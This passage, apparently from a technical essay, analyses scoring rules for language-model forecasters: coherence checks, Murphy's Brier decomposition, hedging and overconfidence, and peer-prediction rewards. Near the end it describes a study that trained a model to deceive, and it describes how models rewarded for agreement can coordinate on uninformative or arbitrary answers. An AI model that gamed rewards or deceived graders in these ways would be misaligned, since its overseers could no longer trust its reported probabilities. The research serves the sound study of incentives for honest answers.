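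In the example, if A happens, the summed Brier score is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10 for the original pair and 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 for the repaired pair. If A doesn't happen, the sums are 0.81 + 0.49 = 1.30 and 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. The score falls by 0.02 either way, which is also the squared distance between the two pairs. This follows from Pythagoras's theorem, because the coherent pairs lie on a straight line that includes both possible outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the projection meets that line at a right angle. The original pair is therefore farther from both outcomes than the repaired pair is.

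The pair 0.5 and 0.5 is equally coherent but has no such guarantee. It scores 0.50 whatever happens, which is much better than the original 1.30 if A doesn't happen but five times as bad as the original 0.10 if A does. How much worse a well-informed forecaster would score on average depends on how often it is right. The other half of the theorem is that no rival can match or beat a coherent forecast in every outcome, so neither 0.5 and 0.5 nor 0.8 and 0.2 is sure to do better than the other.

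The logarithmic arbitrage metric measures how much repair is guaranteed to improve the forecaster's score. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) defines incoherence as the distance to the nearest coherent answers, and shows that repair improves the score by at least this distance. With the logarithmic score, the repaired pair in the example is about 0.82 and 0.18, and the improvement is 0.067 in both outcomes, exactly the value of the arbitrage metric. Shrinkage to k = 0.25 lowers the metric to 0.003 without giving the forecaster that improvement.

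The guarantee covers the total squared error over the related questions, so a single forecast can still get worse. If A happens, repair raises the squared error on A from 0.01 to 0.04, and the total falls only because the error on not-A drops from 0.09 to 0.04. This may partly explain why Paleka and colleagues saw no reliable gain in accuracy when they removed arbitrage from a model's forecasts. Their method repairs a whole group of answers but keeps only the repaired answer to the original question.

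The theorem also concerns proper scores, not the share of questions answered correctly. Dragonevskiy applied projection to the raw answers of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 206 pairs of real-world statements. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on negation pairs but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on paraphrase pairs. Accuracy can fall if, say, a model answers 0.55 and 0.40 to two paraphrases of a question whose answer is yes. Only the first answer is on the right side of 0.5. Projection moves both to 0.475, which improves their summed Brier score but puts both on the wrong side.

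A more basic obstacle is that repair requires the related answers. A model that receives each question in a separate session, as in Andrews and Sarkar's main tests, has no access to the 0.3 it gave for the negation. It would first have to work out the related questions and answer them privately. Shrinkage requires only the current answer, so it is probably easier to learn.

### When the noise is in log-odds

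So far the forecaster has scaled down answers that already contained errors. Suppose instead that it aims for a different probability and makes a new error around that target. Whether this lowers measured incoherence depends on how large the errors are around the new target, and Hess and Levine describe a case where extreme probabilities give the lowest incoherence.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and estimates whether the model takes a statement to be true. It computes a log-odds value and converts it to a probability. Suppose the log-odds have random errors with the same standard deviation everywhere on the scale. The conversion shrinks these errors more when the probability is near 0 or 1. An error of 0.5 in log-odds moves a probability of 0.5 to about 0.62, but moves 0.9 only to about 0.94.

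For small errors, the resulting error in probability has variance S²p²(1 − p)². The negation gap contains two independent errors of this kind, so its expected square is 2S²p²(1 − p)². The logarithmic metric is stricter near 0 and 1, and for small gaps it is approximately the squared gap divided by 4p(1 − p). The expected violation is therefore

$$E[V] \approx \frac{2S^2p^2(1-p)^2}{4p(1-p)} = \frac{S^2\,p(1-p)}{2}.$$

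With S = 0.5, this is 0.25 × 0.25/2 = 0.031 at p = 0.5, 0.25 × 0.09/2 = 0.011 at p = 0.9, and 0.001 at p = 0.99. The metric is stricter near the extremes, but not by enough to offset the smaller errors there. Hess and Levine conclude that the incoherence term alone might make a probe decisive, without the separate penalty on indecision that designers usually add.

The weak point is the assumption that S stays fixed. A probe that ignores its input and always returns log-odds of zero has S = 0. It answers 0.5 to every statement and its negation, so it has no incoherence. Any other constant answer is incoherent. For example, a probe that always returns 0.9 gives a statement and its negation a total of 1.8 rather than 1. The pressure toward decisive answers therefore applies only to a forecaster that can't suppress its own noise, or one that can't ignore the question for some other reason.

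### Which assumptions decide the direction

Whether pressure for coherence favours answers near 0.5 or answers near 0 and 1 depends on three things: whether the forecaster can scale down its errors along with its answers, how its errors vary along the probability scale, and how the metric weighs a gap of a given size. If scaling the answers also scales the errors, as in the first calculation, moving toward 0.5 always reduces the negation gap. If the forecaster instead makes new errors around each new target, the result depends on the other two factors. The table gives results for small independent errors on the negation check.

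| Errors in each answer | Where the gap is smallest | Expected logarithmic violation |
|---|---|---|
| Same size at every p (variance σ²) | Same everywhere | σ²/(2p(1 − p)), least at 0.5 |
| Variance σ²p(1 − p) | Near 0 and 1 | σ²/2, same everywhere |
| Same size in log-odds (variance S²) | Near 0 and 1 | S²p(1 − p)/2, least near 0 and 1 |

The middle row describes a forecaster who simulates the future many times and reports how often the event occurs. Paleka and colleagues assume this kind of sampling noise in a second violation measure, based on statistical hypothesis testing. With this noise, the logarithmic metric doesn't favor moving forecasts either toward or away from 0.5.

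Evidence about real models rules out the first row more clearly than it decides between the other two. When Zhu and Griffiths put the same question to a model five times, the answers varied most near 0.5 and least near 0 and 1, as expected under both of the lower rows. Potash used only test items with true probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 because coherence would otherwise "hold trivially near 0 or 1".

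Potash's measurements also suggest how strong the pressure to move toward 0.5 would be. Rewording the questions changed the gap between a model's direct and recombined answers by 0.16 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol, the steadiest of the seven models, and by 0.64 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The S = 0.5 example implies a typical discrepancy of 0.71 between the two answers, slightly more than any of these. If negation pairs had discrepancies of the sizes Potash measured, the expected violation at p = 0.5 would be about 0.002 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.026 for Claude Haiku 5.5. A pass mark of 0.01 would therefore give GPT-6.1 Sol little reason to change its answers, but a penalty proportional to the violation would still reward it for moving them toward 0.5.

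The starting point also matters if training rescales a model's log-odds instead of its probabilities, as is natural for a system that computes log-odds internally. Halving the log-odds of 0.9 and 0.3 lowers the violation from 0.067 to 0.025, and doubling them raises it to 0.088. For a more confident pair, 0.99 and 0.05, halving raises the violation from 0.016 to 0.020, and doubling lowers it to 0.002. For small discrepancies, the effect reverses at a probability of about 0.92 (or 0.08). Small adjustments that reduce the violation would therefore push moderate answers toward 0.5 and confident ones toward 0 or 1.

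Dragonevskiy reports that his failed training runs ended either with 0.5 for every answer or with extreme answers that were consistent with each other. He also compared two sizes of Qwen2.5 before any such training, using a decisiveness scale from 0 (a coin flip) to 1 (certainty). The smaller model mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.7 and had a median incoherence of 0.024. The larger model scored close to 1 on almost every kind of question and had a median incoherence of 0.0001. He attributes at least part of that apparent coherence to overconfidence. SmolLM3, from a different family, was much more confident about real things than invented ones, so the pattern isn't universal.

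## What hedging costs when outcomes are known

Moderate and extreme answers can be equally coherent, so a coherence check can't show which forecaster knows more. The Brier score can show this once the events have resolved. Its components also show whether a forecaster lost accuracy by committing to too little, claiming too much, or not knowing the answer.

### Murphy's decomposition

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the standard way of splitting the score in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Sort the questions into groups that received the same forecast. Group k contains nₖ of the N questions, the forecaster gave each of them the probability pₖ, and a fraction oₖ of them came true. Within the group, the events that happened each score (1 − pₖ)² and the rest each score pₖ², so the average is

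$$o_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-o_k)\,p_k^2 = (p_k - o_k)^2 + o_k(1-o_k).$$

The squared difference on the right is zero if the stated probability matched the frequency. The other term is the variance of the outcomes within the group, which the forecaster can't remove without telling the group's members apart. By the usual rule for variances, the average variance within groups equals the total variance minus the variance between groups. If ō is the base rate, the fraction of all N questions that came true, this gives the formula as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, state it:

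$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Calibration error is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Murphy calls it "reliability", although a lower value is better. Resolution measures how far each group's frequency lies from the base rate, and it is high when the forecaster has separated likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and is 0.25 when half of them come true and 0.09 when a tenth do.

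Real forecasters rarely use the same number often enough to form groups, so graders put similar forecasts into bins, such as 0.5 to 0.6. Binning makes the formula approximate.

### Four forecasters, 100 questions

Suppose 100 bills are before a parliament. The government backs 50 of them, and 40 of those pass. Of the other 50, 10 pass. Four forecasters each give a probability that each bill will pass and a probability that it won't. The two always sum to 1, so all four forecasters are perfectly coherent. In the table, sharpness is the average squared distance of the forecasts from 0.5, which is also the base rate here.

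| Forecaster | Backed / not backed | Calibration error | Resolution | Sharpness | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Informed | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Shrunk | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Dogmatic | 1 / 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since half of the events it rates at 0.5 do happen. Its whole loss comes from its lack of resolution. Someone who knows which bills the government backs and still says 0.5 every time forgoes the full 0.09 by which that knowledge could have improved their score.

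The shrunk forecaster has the same resolution as the informed one, because it still separates the two kinds of bill. Its loss shows up as calibration error, and specifically as underconfidence: events it rates at 0.6 happen 80% of the time. If a calibrated forecaster moves its answers toward the base rate by a factor k, as in the shrinkage formula above, the cost is

$$(1-k)^2 \times \text{resolution}.$$

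Here k is 1/3, so hedging adds 4/9 of 0.09, or 0.04, to the Brier score. This increase is quadratic in the amount of shrinkage, so a slight hedge adds very little. Shrinking by k = 0.83, the best choice against an equal mix of negation and But checks in the earlier calculation, would add only 0.0026.

The dogmatist's answers are more extreme than the informed forecaster's by the same amount that the shrunk forecaster's are less extreme, and the Brier score penalises both equally. But under the logarithmic score, where lower is better, the informed forecaster gets 0.50, the shrunk one 0.59 and the constant one 0.69, while the dogmatist's score becomes infinite the first time a backed bill fails.

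An answer of 0.5 is neutral only when the base rate is close to 0.5, as it is here, where half of the bills pass. If only a tenth passed, a forecaster who always said 0.5 would still score 0.25, but would now have a calibration error of 0.16. One who always said 0.1 would score 0.09 without being able to tell any two bills apart.

### What recalibration can repair

Anyone with a record of the shrunk forecaster's past answers can see that events it gave 0.6 happened 80% of the time and read 0.6 as 0.8 from then on, which brings the score back to 0.16. Nobody can do this for the constant forecaster, because it gives the same answer for a backed bill as for any other. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert state the general rule in forecast verification that statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration but can't add resolution.

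*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports the effect of applying Platt scaling to Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts. Platt scaling multiplies a forecast's log-odds by a constant and adds another, with both constants usually fitted to past outcomes. It lowered the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. Expected calibration error, the average absolute gap between stated probability and frequency across bins, fell from 0.104 to 0.034. But the AUC stayed at 0.723. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counting half. It depends only on how the forecasts rank events, so it is 0.80 for the informed, shrunk and dogmatic forecasters above and 0.50 for the constant one. The human baseline on the same questions had an AUC of 0.958 and a Brier score of 0.061. Most of Claude's remaining deficit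 therefore came from lacking information or failing to use it, and no adjustment that only mapped its probabilities to new values would have closed the gap.

Shrinkage is fully reversible only if the forecaster's errors shrink along with its answers. Suppose the forecaster aims for 0.6 and 0.4 but adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each answer. About a sixth of its answers will fall on the wrong side of 0.5, compared with about one in 700 if it had aimed for 0.8 and 0.2 with the same size of error. Some of the resolution is permanently lost, because an answer of 0.5 could have come from either kind of bill.

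### Sharpness, resolution and refinement

People often use these three words for the same virtue, but they differ in whether anyone needs outcomes to measure them. Sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone. Resolution depends on the frequencies oₖ, and so does refinement, the average variance left within the groups:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k\,o_k(1-o_k) = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution}.$$

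This equals 0.25 for the constant forecaster and 0.16 for the other three, and lower is better. (The vocabulary is a trap. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) follows an older usage in which this quantity is called "sharpness".)

In the early 1980s the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg used refinement to compare calibrated forecasters. Roughly, one forecaster is at least as refined as another if someone could imitate the second's forecasts using only the first's, plus some randomness if necessary. The informed forecaster is more refined than the constant one, because anyone can produce the constant forecast by ignoring the informed forecasts, but nobody can recover the informed forecasts from the constant one. Some forecasters can't be ranked against each other, because each may know things the other doesn't. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and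 the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the idea beyond the Brier score and shows that being better informed in this sense improves the resolution term.

Calibration alone is poor evidence that a forecaster knows anything. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, show this with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts of a number, such as a temperature. Each outcome comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, whose centre changes daily. An ideal forecaster sees the centre and states the right curve. A "climatological" forecaster states the same wide curve every day, based on the long-run record. Both pass the standard calibration test, which checks that outcomes fall equally often in every part of the stated curve. But the climatological forecaster's 90% range is 4.7 units wide, compared with 3.3 for the ideal forecaster.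 Two deliberately biased forecasters also pass, or come too close to passing for the test to detect their bias.

A forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. The economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that someone who sees each outcome before making the next forecast, and who may randomise, can guarantee calibration in the long run whatever happens.

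Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Murphy's formula shows why for yes-or-no questions. If a forecaster is calibrated, pₖ equals oₖ in every group, so the spread of its forecasts around the base rate equals its resolution. So among calibrated forecasters, the sharper one knows more about the outcomes. The informed forecaster, for example, is calibrated, and its sharpness and resolution are both 0.09.

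The principle fails without the calibration condition. The dogmatist is the sharpest of the four but has no more resolution than the shrunk forecaster. Someone who tosses a coin for each bill and announces 0 or 1 is as sharp as the dogmatist but has no resolution. Their Brier score is 0.50, twice as bad as the 0.25 they would get by always saying 0.5. Checking calibration requires outcomes, so a grader without them can measure sharpness but can't tell whether it is justified.

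### Do current models hedge?

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) report in *AIA Forecaster* that language models often state about 0.6 when the true probability is about 0.85, and they attribute this to training on human feedback. Their system averages ten runs per question, then pushes the average away from 0.5 using Platt scaling with a fixed multiplier of √3. On 498 questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, the correction improved the Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108.

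Human feedback is probably not the whole explanation. When Alur and colleagues applied the same correction to the median forecasts of human experts, who had not been trained the way chatbots are, the best multiplier in hindsight was 1.72, almost exactly √3. Averaging causes underconfidence even when no forecaster hedges. If two forecasters start from even odds, find independent evidence and each arrive at 0.8, their combined evidence supports about 0.94, but their average is still 0.8.

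The correction also doesn't help every system. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested the same multiplier on single runs of a GPT-5.1 forecaster with access to news. The multiplier made the Brier score 1.7% worse and produced 28% more violations of the rule that the probabilities of exhaustive, exclusive alternatives must add up to 1. The parliament example shows how a score can get worse, since extremising helps only a forecaster who was underconfident. A multiplier of √3 turns the shrunk forecaster's 0.6 into 0.67 and improves its score from 0.20 to 0.177, but it turns the informed forecaster's 0.8 into 0.92 and worsens its score from 0.16 to 0.174.

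Yuan and colleagues also tried shrinking forecasts slightly toward the average of each group of related questions rather than toward 0.5. This improved the Brier score by 0.9%, compared with 2.8% for repairing the forecasts by projection and 6.6% for averaging ten runs.

Other recent measurements show overconfidence, sometimes in answers that look cautious. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested EF-8B, a small model built for forecasting, on open-ended questions. Its stated confidence averaged about 50%, but only about 37% of its answers were correct. More random sampling made its answers to the same question vary much more but barely changed its stated confidence.

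In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found a far larger gap. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling, and state a probability for each. On the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, its average forecast was 0.617, but it settled nine. Its Brier score was 0.351. Putting their binned results into Murphy's formula gives a calibration error of about 0.267, a resolution of 0.010 and an uncertainty of 0.093. Always forecasting 0.5 would have scored 0.25, and always forecasting 0.1 would have scored about 0.093.

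Part of this overconfidence comes from the design, because the model was more likely to list problems it overrated. The forecasts still ranked problems better than chance, with an AUC of 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician choosing what to try next could use the ranking and ignore the probabilities.

The direction of the error can also depend on the question format. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions about future scientific results, with expected calibration errors of 0.033 and 0.022. But when asked whether an advance was feasible, every model tested was overconfident, with errors between 0.16 and 0.31. So a developer can't assume that a model hedges and correct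 for it.

### Low resolution without much miscalibration

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without news or search. For Claude Opus, on events after its training data ended, the paper reports a calibration error of 0.012, a resolution of 0.034 and an uncertainty of 0.215, for a Brier score of 0.193. Perfect recalibration would improve the score only to about 0.181. The four Claude models, all at least a generation old, scored 0.024 to 0.033 better than a forecaster who always states the base rate.

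Li and colleagues call these "hedged predictions", partly because the Claude models' errors were strongly correlated with one another, averaging 0.75 for the later events. But I'd expect honest uncertainty to produce the same numbers.

A model with no news about an event has little evidence on which to base a forecast, and models trained on similar data will tend to miss the same surprises. Low resolution means that the answers contain little information, but it can't establish whether the forecaster withheld any.

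Training on outcomes improves both parts of the score, calibration more than discrimination. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 resolved news questions, with each of five proper scores as the reward, and tested it on 965 others. Always stating the base rate of 28.5% would have earned a Brier score of 0.204 on the test questions. The untrained model scored 0.186, and the version rewarded with the Brier score reached 0.165. That version's expected calibration error fell by about half, from 0.110 to 0.057, while its AUC rose only from 0.725 to 0.751. The logarithmic reward produced the best calibration, with an error of 0.043. A reward that concentrates its penalties on errors near 0.5 left the calibration error at 0.095, so training on different proper scores can produce different calibration even though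 the same answer is ideal under each.

A proper score gives a forecaster who knows little not much reason to commit to an answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models to name an answer and state a probability q that it is right. Their version of the Brier score gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance c of being right, the expected reward is 2cq − q², which peaks at c² when q = c. The expected reward for a guess with a 10% chance is therefore at most 0.01 higher than for stating zero confidence in any answer. This may be why Chandak and colleagues found that rewarding the Brier score alone discouraged exploration on hard questions. Rewarding accuracy alone damaged calibration, so they combined the two.

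### Adding a coherence penalty to the Brier score

Outcomes limit how far a coherence penalty can push a forecaster toward 0.5. Suppose the informed forecaster's answers on the 100 bills contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. If it shrinks them by k, its expected Brier score is

$$0.16 + 0.09\,(1-k)^2 + 0.01\,k^2,$$

which is lowest at k = 0.9. Adding the squared negation gap as a penalty contributes another 0.02k² and moves the best k to 0.75, at a cost of about 0.002 in accuracy. If the penalty counts ten times as much, the best k is 0.3 and the Brier score rises from 0.169 to 0.205.

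Yuan and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of this kind. The model read groups of related forecasts and the reasoning behind them, then revised the forecasts to reduce the Brier score, incoherence and distance from the original forecasts, with roughly equal weights. The Brier score improved by 9.3% and incoherence fell by more than 80%. When they retrained the model without the coherence penalty, the Brier score improved by 9.7%, a difference well within chance. The penalty therefore did not detectably reduce accuracy, although the term that kept revisions close to the original forecasts would also have discouraged hedging.

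## Why no score can penalise hedging without outcomes

Yuan and colleagues had outcomes to counterbalance their coherence penalty. Coherence checks are meant for questions whose outcomes nobody knows, and no formula can substitute for those outcomes. Suppose two forecasters both answer 0.5 when asked whether a port will close next month. One knows nothing about the port, and the other has good evidence that it will close. A score computed from their answers alone must treat them identically. Penalising both for saying 0.5 would penalise honest uncertainty as much as hedging.

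### The argument

1. The reward is some function S(r) of the forecaster's reports r and of nothing else.
2. A forecaster who reports r therefore expects to receive exactly S(r), whatever it believes about the events.
3. So if some report earns the most for a forecaster who believes 0.9, the same report earns the most for one who believes 0.5 or 0.1.
4. A strictly proper score makes 0.9 the only best report for the first forecaster and 0.5 the only best report for the second. No S(r) can do both.

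The argument holds however many questions r covers and however complicated S is, even if the grader asks the same model a thousand times and compares the replies. Andrews suggests letting a second model invent new test questions in response to the first model's record, which should expose more incoherence. But if the second model has no information about the outcomes, the reward still depends only on how the first model answers. Each way of answering would get the same reward if every event had turned out the opposite way.

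This claim is about which answers earn the most reward, and training doesn't always reach those answers. A pretrained language model has already learned a great deal, and a coherence penalty may leave most of that knowledge intact, but the reward gives no incentive to preserve it.

### Scoring a forecaster against its own probabilities

One tempting repair is to keep the proper score and let the forecaster's own probability replace the missing outcome. If it states q, the grader pretends that the event happens with probability q and computes the average score. For the logarithmic score, where higher is now better, this gives

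$$q\log q + (1-q)\log(1-q),$$

which is negative entropy. It is lowest at q = 0.5 and highest at 0 and 1. The Brier version is a penalty of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 and zero at certainty. A forecaster who believes 0.8 should therefore report 1.

Other proper scores have the same problem. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) restates the theorem that every strictly proper score comes from a convex function, meaning one that curves upward. That function gives the score a forecaster expects when it believes its own report, so the expected score is highest at an end of the range. Designers sometimes add an entropy term to discourage indecision, but the term can't distinguish confidence based on knowledge from unfounded confidence.

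The grader could instead score the model against a frozen copy of the model. Since the model can't change the copy's answers, it gains by reproducing them, including any hedges, and no longer gains by becoming certain.

### Other forecasters as a stand-in for the truth

The argument fails if the reward also depends on someone else's reports. My belief about the port affects what I expect other informed people to say about it, so my best answer can depend on that belief. Economists call such rewards peer prediction. Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 such schemes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*.

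The simplest scheme rewards people for agreeing, which can cause them to hedge. In Lehmann's example, two players label the same picture and earn points if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to hedge by writing "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

With probabilities the effect can be worse. Suppose an event has even odds, and two forecasters each get a private clue that is right 80% of the time, with errors that are independent of each other. A forecaster whose clue says yes believes 0.8. She expects the other clue to say yes with probability

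$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

If a Brier-style score compares her report with the other forecaster's honest probability, her best report is 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2, or about 0.61. But the other forecaster can reason the same way, which lowers her best report to 0.54, then 0.51, and so on towards 0.5. The only equilibria, where neither gains by changing alone, are those in which both ignore their clues and state the same number. Developers who reward copies of a model for predicting each other's answers should expect the same pressure to ignore evidence.

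More elaborate schemes try to remove it. The economist Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. It asks each respondent for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score for an answer as

$$\log\frac{\text{actual frequency of the answer}}{\text{geometric mean of its predicted frequencies}}.$$

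This score rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. It favours honesty because people who hold an opinion have reason to expect it to be more common than other people expect. In the two-clue example, extended to a large crowd, a person whose clue points to yes expects a score of about 0.13 for answering yes and −0.43 for answering no. The result holds only if people share the same starting beliefs (a common prior), the group is very large, and the respondent trusts the others to be truthful. The full scores, which also grade the predictions, sum to zero across the group. If everyone answers "unsure" and predicts that everyone else will too, everyone gets zero, so the group as a whole loses nothing by hedging.

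Multi-task schemes compare two people's answers over many questions and subtract the agreement that chance would produce. Honest forecasters in the example agree 68% of the time when chance would give 50%, so they earn 0.18. Two forecasters who always say yes agree every time, but chance would also give 100%, so they earn zero. Always saying yes is still an equilibrium, because if one forecaster does it, the other earns zero whatever she does. These schemes require similar questions and people who use the same strategy on all of them.

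Surrogate scoring rules, the subject of Liu and Chen's paper, correct a peer's answer for its known errors. Let e₁ be the chance that the peer says no when the truth is yes, and e₀ the chance that the peer says yes when the truth is no. If S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) are the proper scores for report q when the event does and doesn't happen, the forecaster receives

$$\frac{(1-e_0)\,S(q,1) - e_1\,S(q,0)}{1-e_0-e_1}$$

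when the peer says yes, and the mirror image when the peer says no. Averaged over the peer's errors, this equals the true score exactly, so a forecaster who believes 0.8 should again report 0.8. If the peer always says yes, then e₁ = 0 and e₀ = 1, and the formula divides by zero.

Error rates are hard to find without outcomes. Liu and Chen estimate them from the pattern of agreement among forecasters, assuming that errors are independent given the truth, that each person's error rates are the same across many questions, and that clues are better than chance. They also need outside information about whether yes or no is more often the true answer. *Replication Markets*, a project that collected forecasts of whether published studies would replicate, describes using the method in its 2020 report. A related scheme scores people against the group's average forecast. *Forecast Aggregation via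 Peer Prediction* (2019) reports a recommendation to move that average further from 0.5 before scoring, but this has no effect if everyone forecasts 0.5.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) scores forecasters against a better-informed peer. Forecasters report in turn, each seeing the earlier reports, and the market has a fixed probability of closing after each report. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else is paid according to how much they moved the forecast toward the final one, which draws on the most information. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if forecasters are rational and share a prior, if their clues are independent given the truth, and if different clues lead to different beliefs. The market must also attract enough informed people. If everyone repeats the prior, the forecast never moves and everyone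 paid by score earns zero. A lone honest forecaster who moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 loses 0.22 on the logarithmic score if the others ignore her and the market closes at 0.5.

### An arbitrary rule can pay better than honesty

Several of these schemes give no reward for a shared constant answer, so a group of hedgers would gain by switching together to honesty. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that the group may gain even more by basing its answers on a different shared clue. For example, students who grade each other's essays are supposed to judge quality, but they would agree almost perfectly if they all graded by length, which they can see without reading. The paper proves that no scheme based only on reports can guarantee that honesty earns the highest reward unless its designer knows how the relevant clues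 are distributed, because the reports alone don't show which shared clue is being rewarded.

Forecasters could also use an irrelevant rule, such as saying yes when the question has an even number of letters. The table compares this rule with honest answers and a constant answer in the two-clue example, assuming that half the questions have an even number of letters. The last two rows show rewards, described below, that researchers have used with language models.

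| Reward | Honest answers | Everyone says yes | Everyone counts letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.68 | 1 | 1 |
| Agreement minus chance | 0.18 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Product of determinants | 0.008 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Help in predicting a peer (log score) | 0.07 | 0 | 0.69 |

In experiments, people have sometimes coordinated on uninformative answers, though other studies found honest reporting. Lehmann considers the evidence for these scoring schemes too weak to recommend them yet. He partly blames their complexity, since an incentive can't affect respondents who don't understand it. That argument is weaker for a trained model, which can learn what a formula rewards without understanding it.

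### Peer prediction between language models

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses several models to judge whether another model's answers are correct. For each pair of judges, the method counts how often both say "correct", both say "incorrect", or they disagree in either direction. It puts these four counts in a 2 × 2 matrix, whose determinant is the product of the two agreement counts minus the product of the two disagreement counts. It does this separately for each half of the questions and rewards each judge with the product of the two determinants. If the other judges are informative, a judge that flips a tenth of its verdicts at random multiplies each expected determinant by 0.8, which lowers its expected reward to 0.64 of what it would have been.

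But a judge who flips every verdict gets the same reward, because both determinants change sign and their product stays the same. Chen and colleagues avoid such outcomes by keeping each judge close to a reference policy, for example a truthful one. Their method raised accuracy on several multiple-choice benchmarks by more than 10% over existing methods, which suggests that it works when the judges start with mostly sound opinions. It doesn't show that the rewards alone would make dishonest or hedging judges answer truthfully.

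Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, reward free-form answers. A separate "expert" model estimates the probability of one participant's answer, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The second participant earns

$$\log P(\text{first answer} \mid \text{second answer}) - \log P(\text{first answer}).$$

An empty answer doesn't help the expert, so it should score about zero. In their main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues used 50,000 false answers to teach Llama-3.1-8B to deceive, then trained it on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. The second step restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. A model fifty times larger, used as an ordinary judge, worked less well.

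These experiments tested deception rather than noncommittal answers such as "I don't know". The theory implies that uninformative answers should score badly, and larger models tended to outscore smaller ones, but neither is a direct test of hedging. The theory also assumes that all the models share a prior, or that there are many of them with representative differences, and it only covers one participant deviating alone. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers outscored honest ones when at least two participants were deceptive. This mostly did not happen with a smaller expert.

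The scores' reliability also varied by subject and by choice of expert. Their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 across mathematics topics but −0.56 across general-knowledge topics. For individual answers, the correlation with correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on a few tasks with known answers. This is sensible, but the method then uses some outcome labels.

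The assumption that errors are independent is the hardest to defend for language models. The different Claude models that Li and colleagues tested made strongly correlated errors, and copies of one model will usually be even more alike. If every copy has learned to hedge on the same topics, comparing their answers won't reveal the hedging.

### Outcomes for some of the questions

A grader that knows a few outcomes doesn't need peers' answers. Suppose it scores a random fraction r of the questions with a proper score and gives a fixed score for the rest. Multiplying a proper score by r doesn't change which report is best, so Lehmann points out that honesty remains optimal for any r above zero.

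Adding peer prediction to the unscored questions can weaken the incentive to be honest. In the two-clue example, suppose the grader pays according to the rate of agreement minus the rate expected by chance, comparing answers with the truth on scored questions and with a peer's answers on the others. If the grader scores a fraction r of the questions, honest forecasters earn 0.30r + 0.18(1 − r), while letter-counters earn 0.50(1 − r). Honesty pays better only if the grader scores more than about 52% of questions. If unscored questions earn a flat payment instead, scoring any fraction of questions makes honesty pay better. Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for all the peer-prediction schemes they examined. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) notes that the case for random checks alone is this strong only when finding the answer takes no effort. When it does take effort,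 the checks must be frequent enough to make careful work worthwhile.

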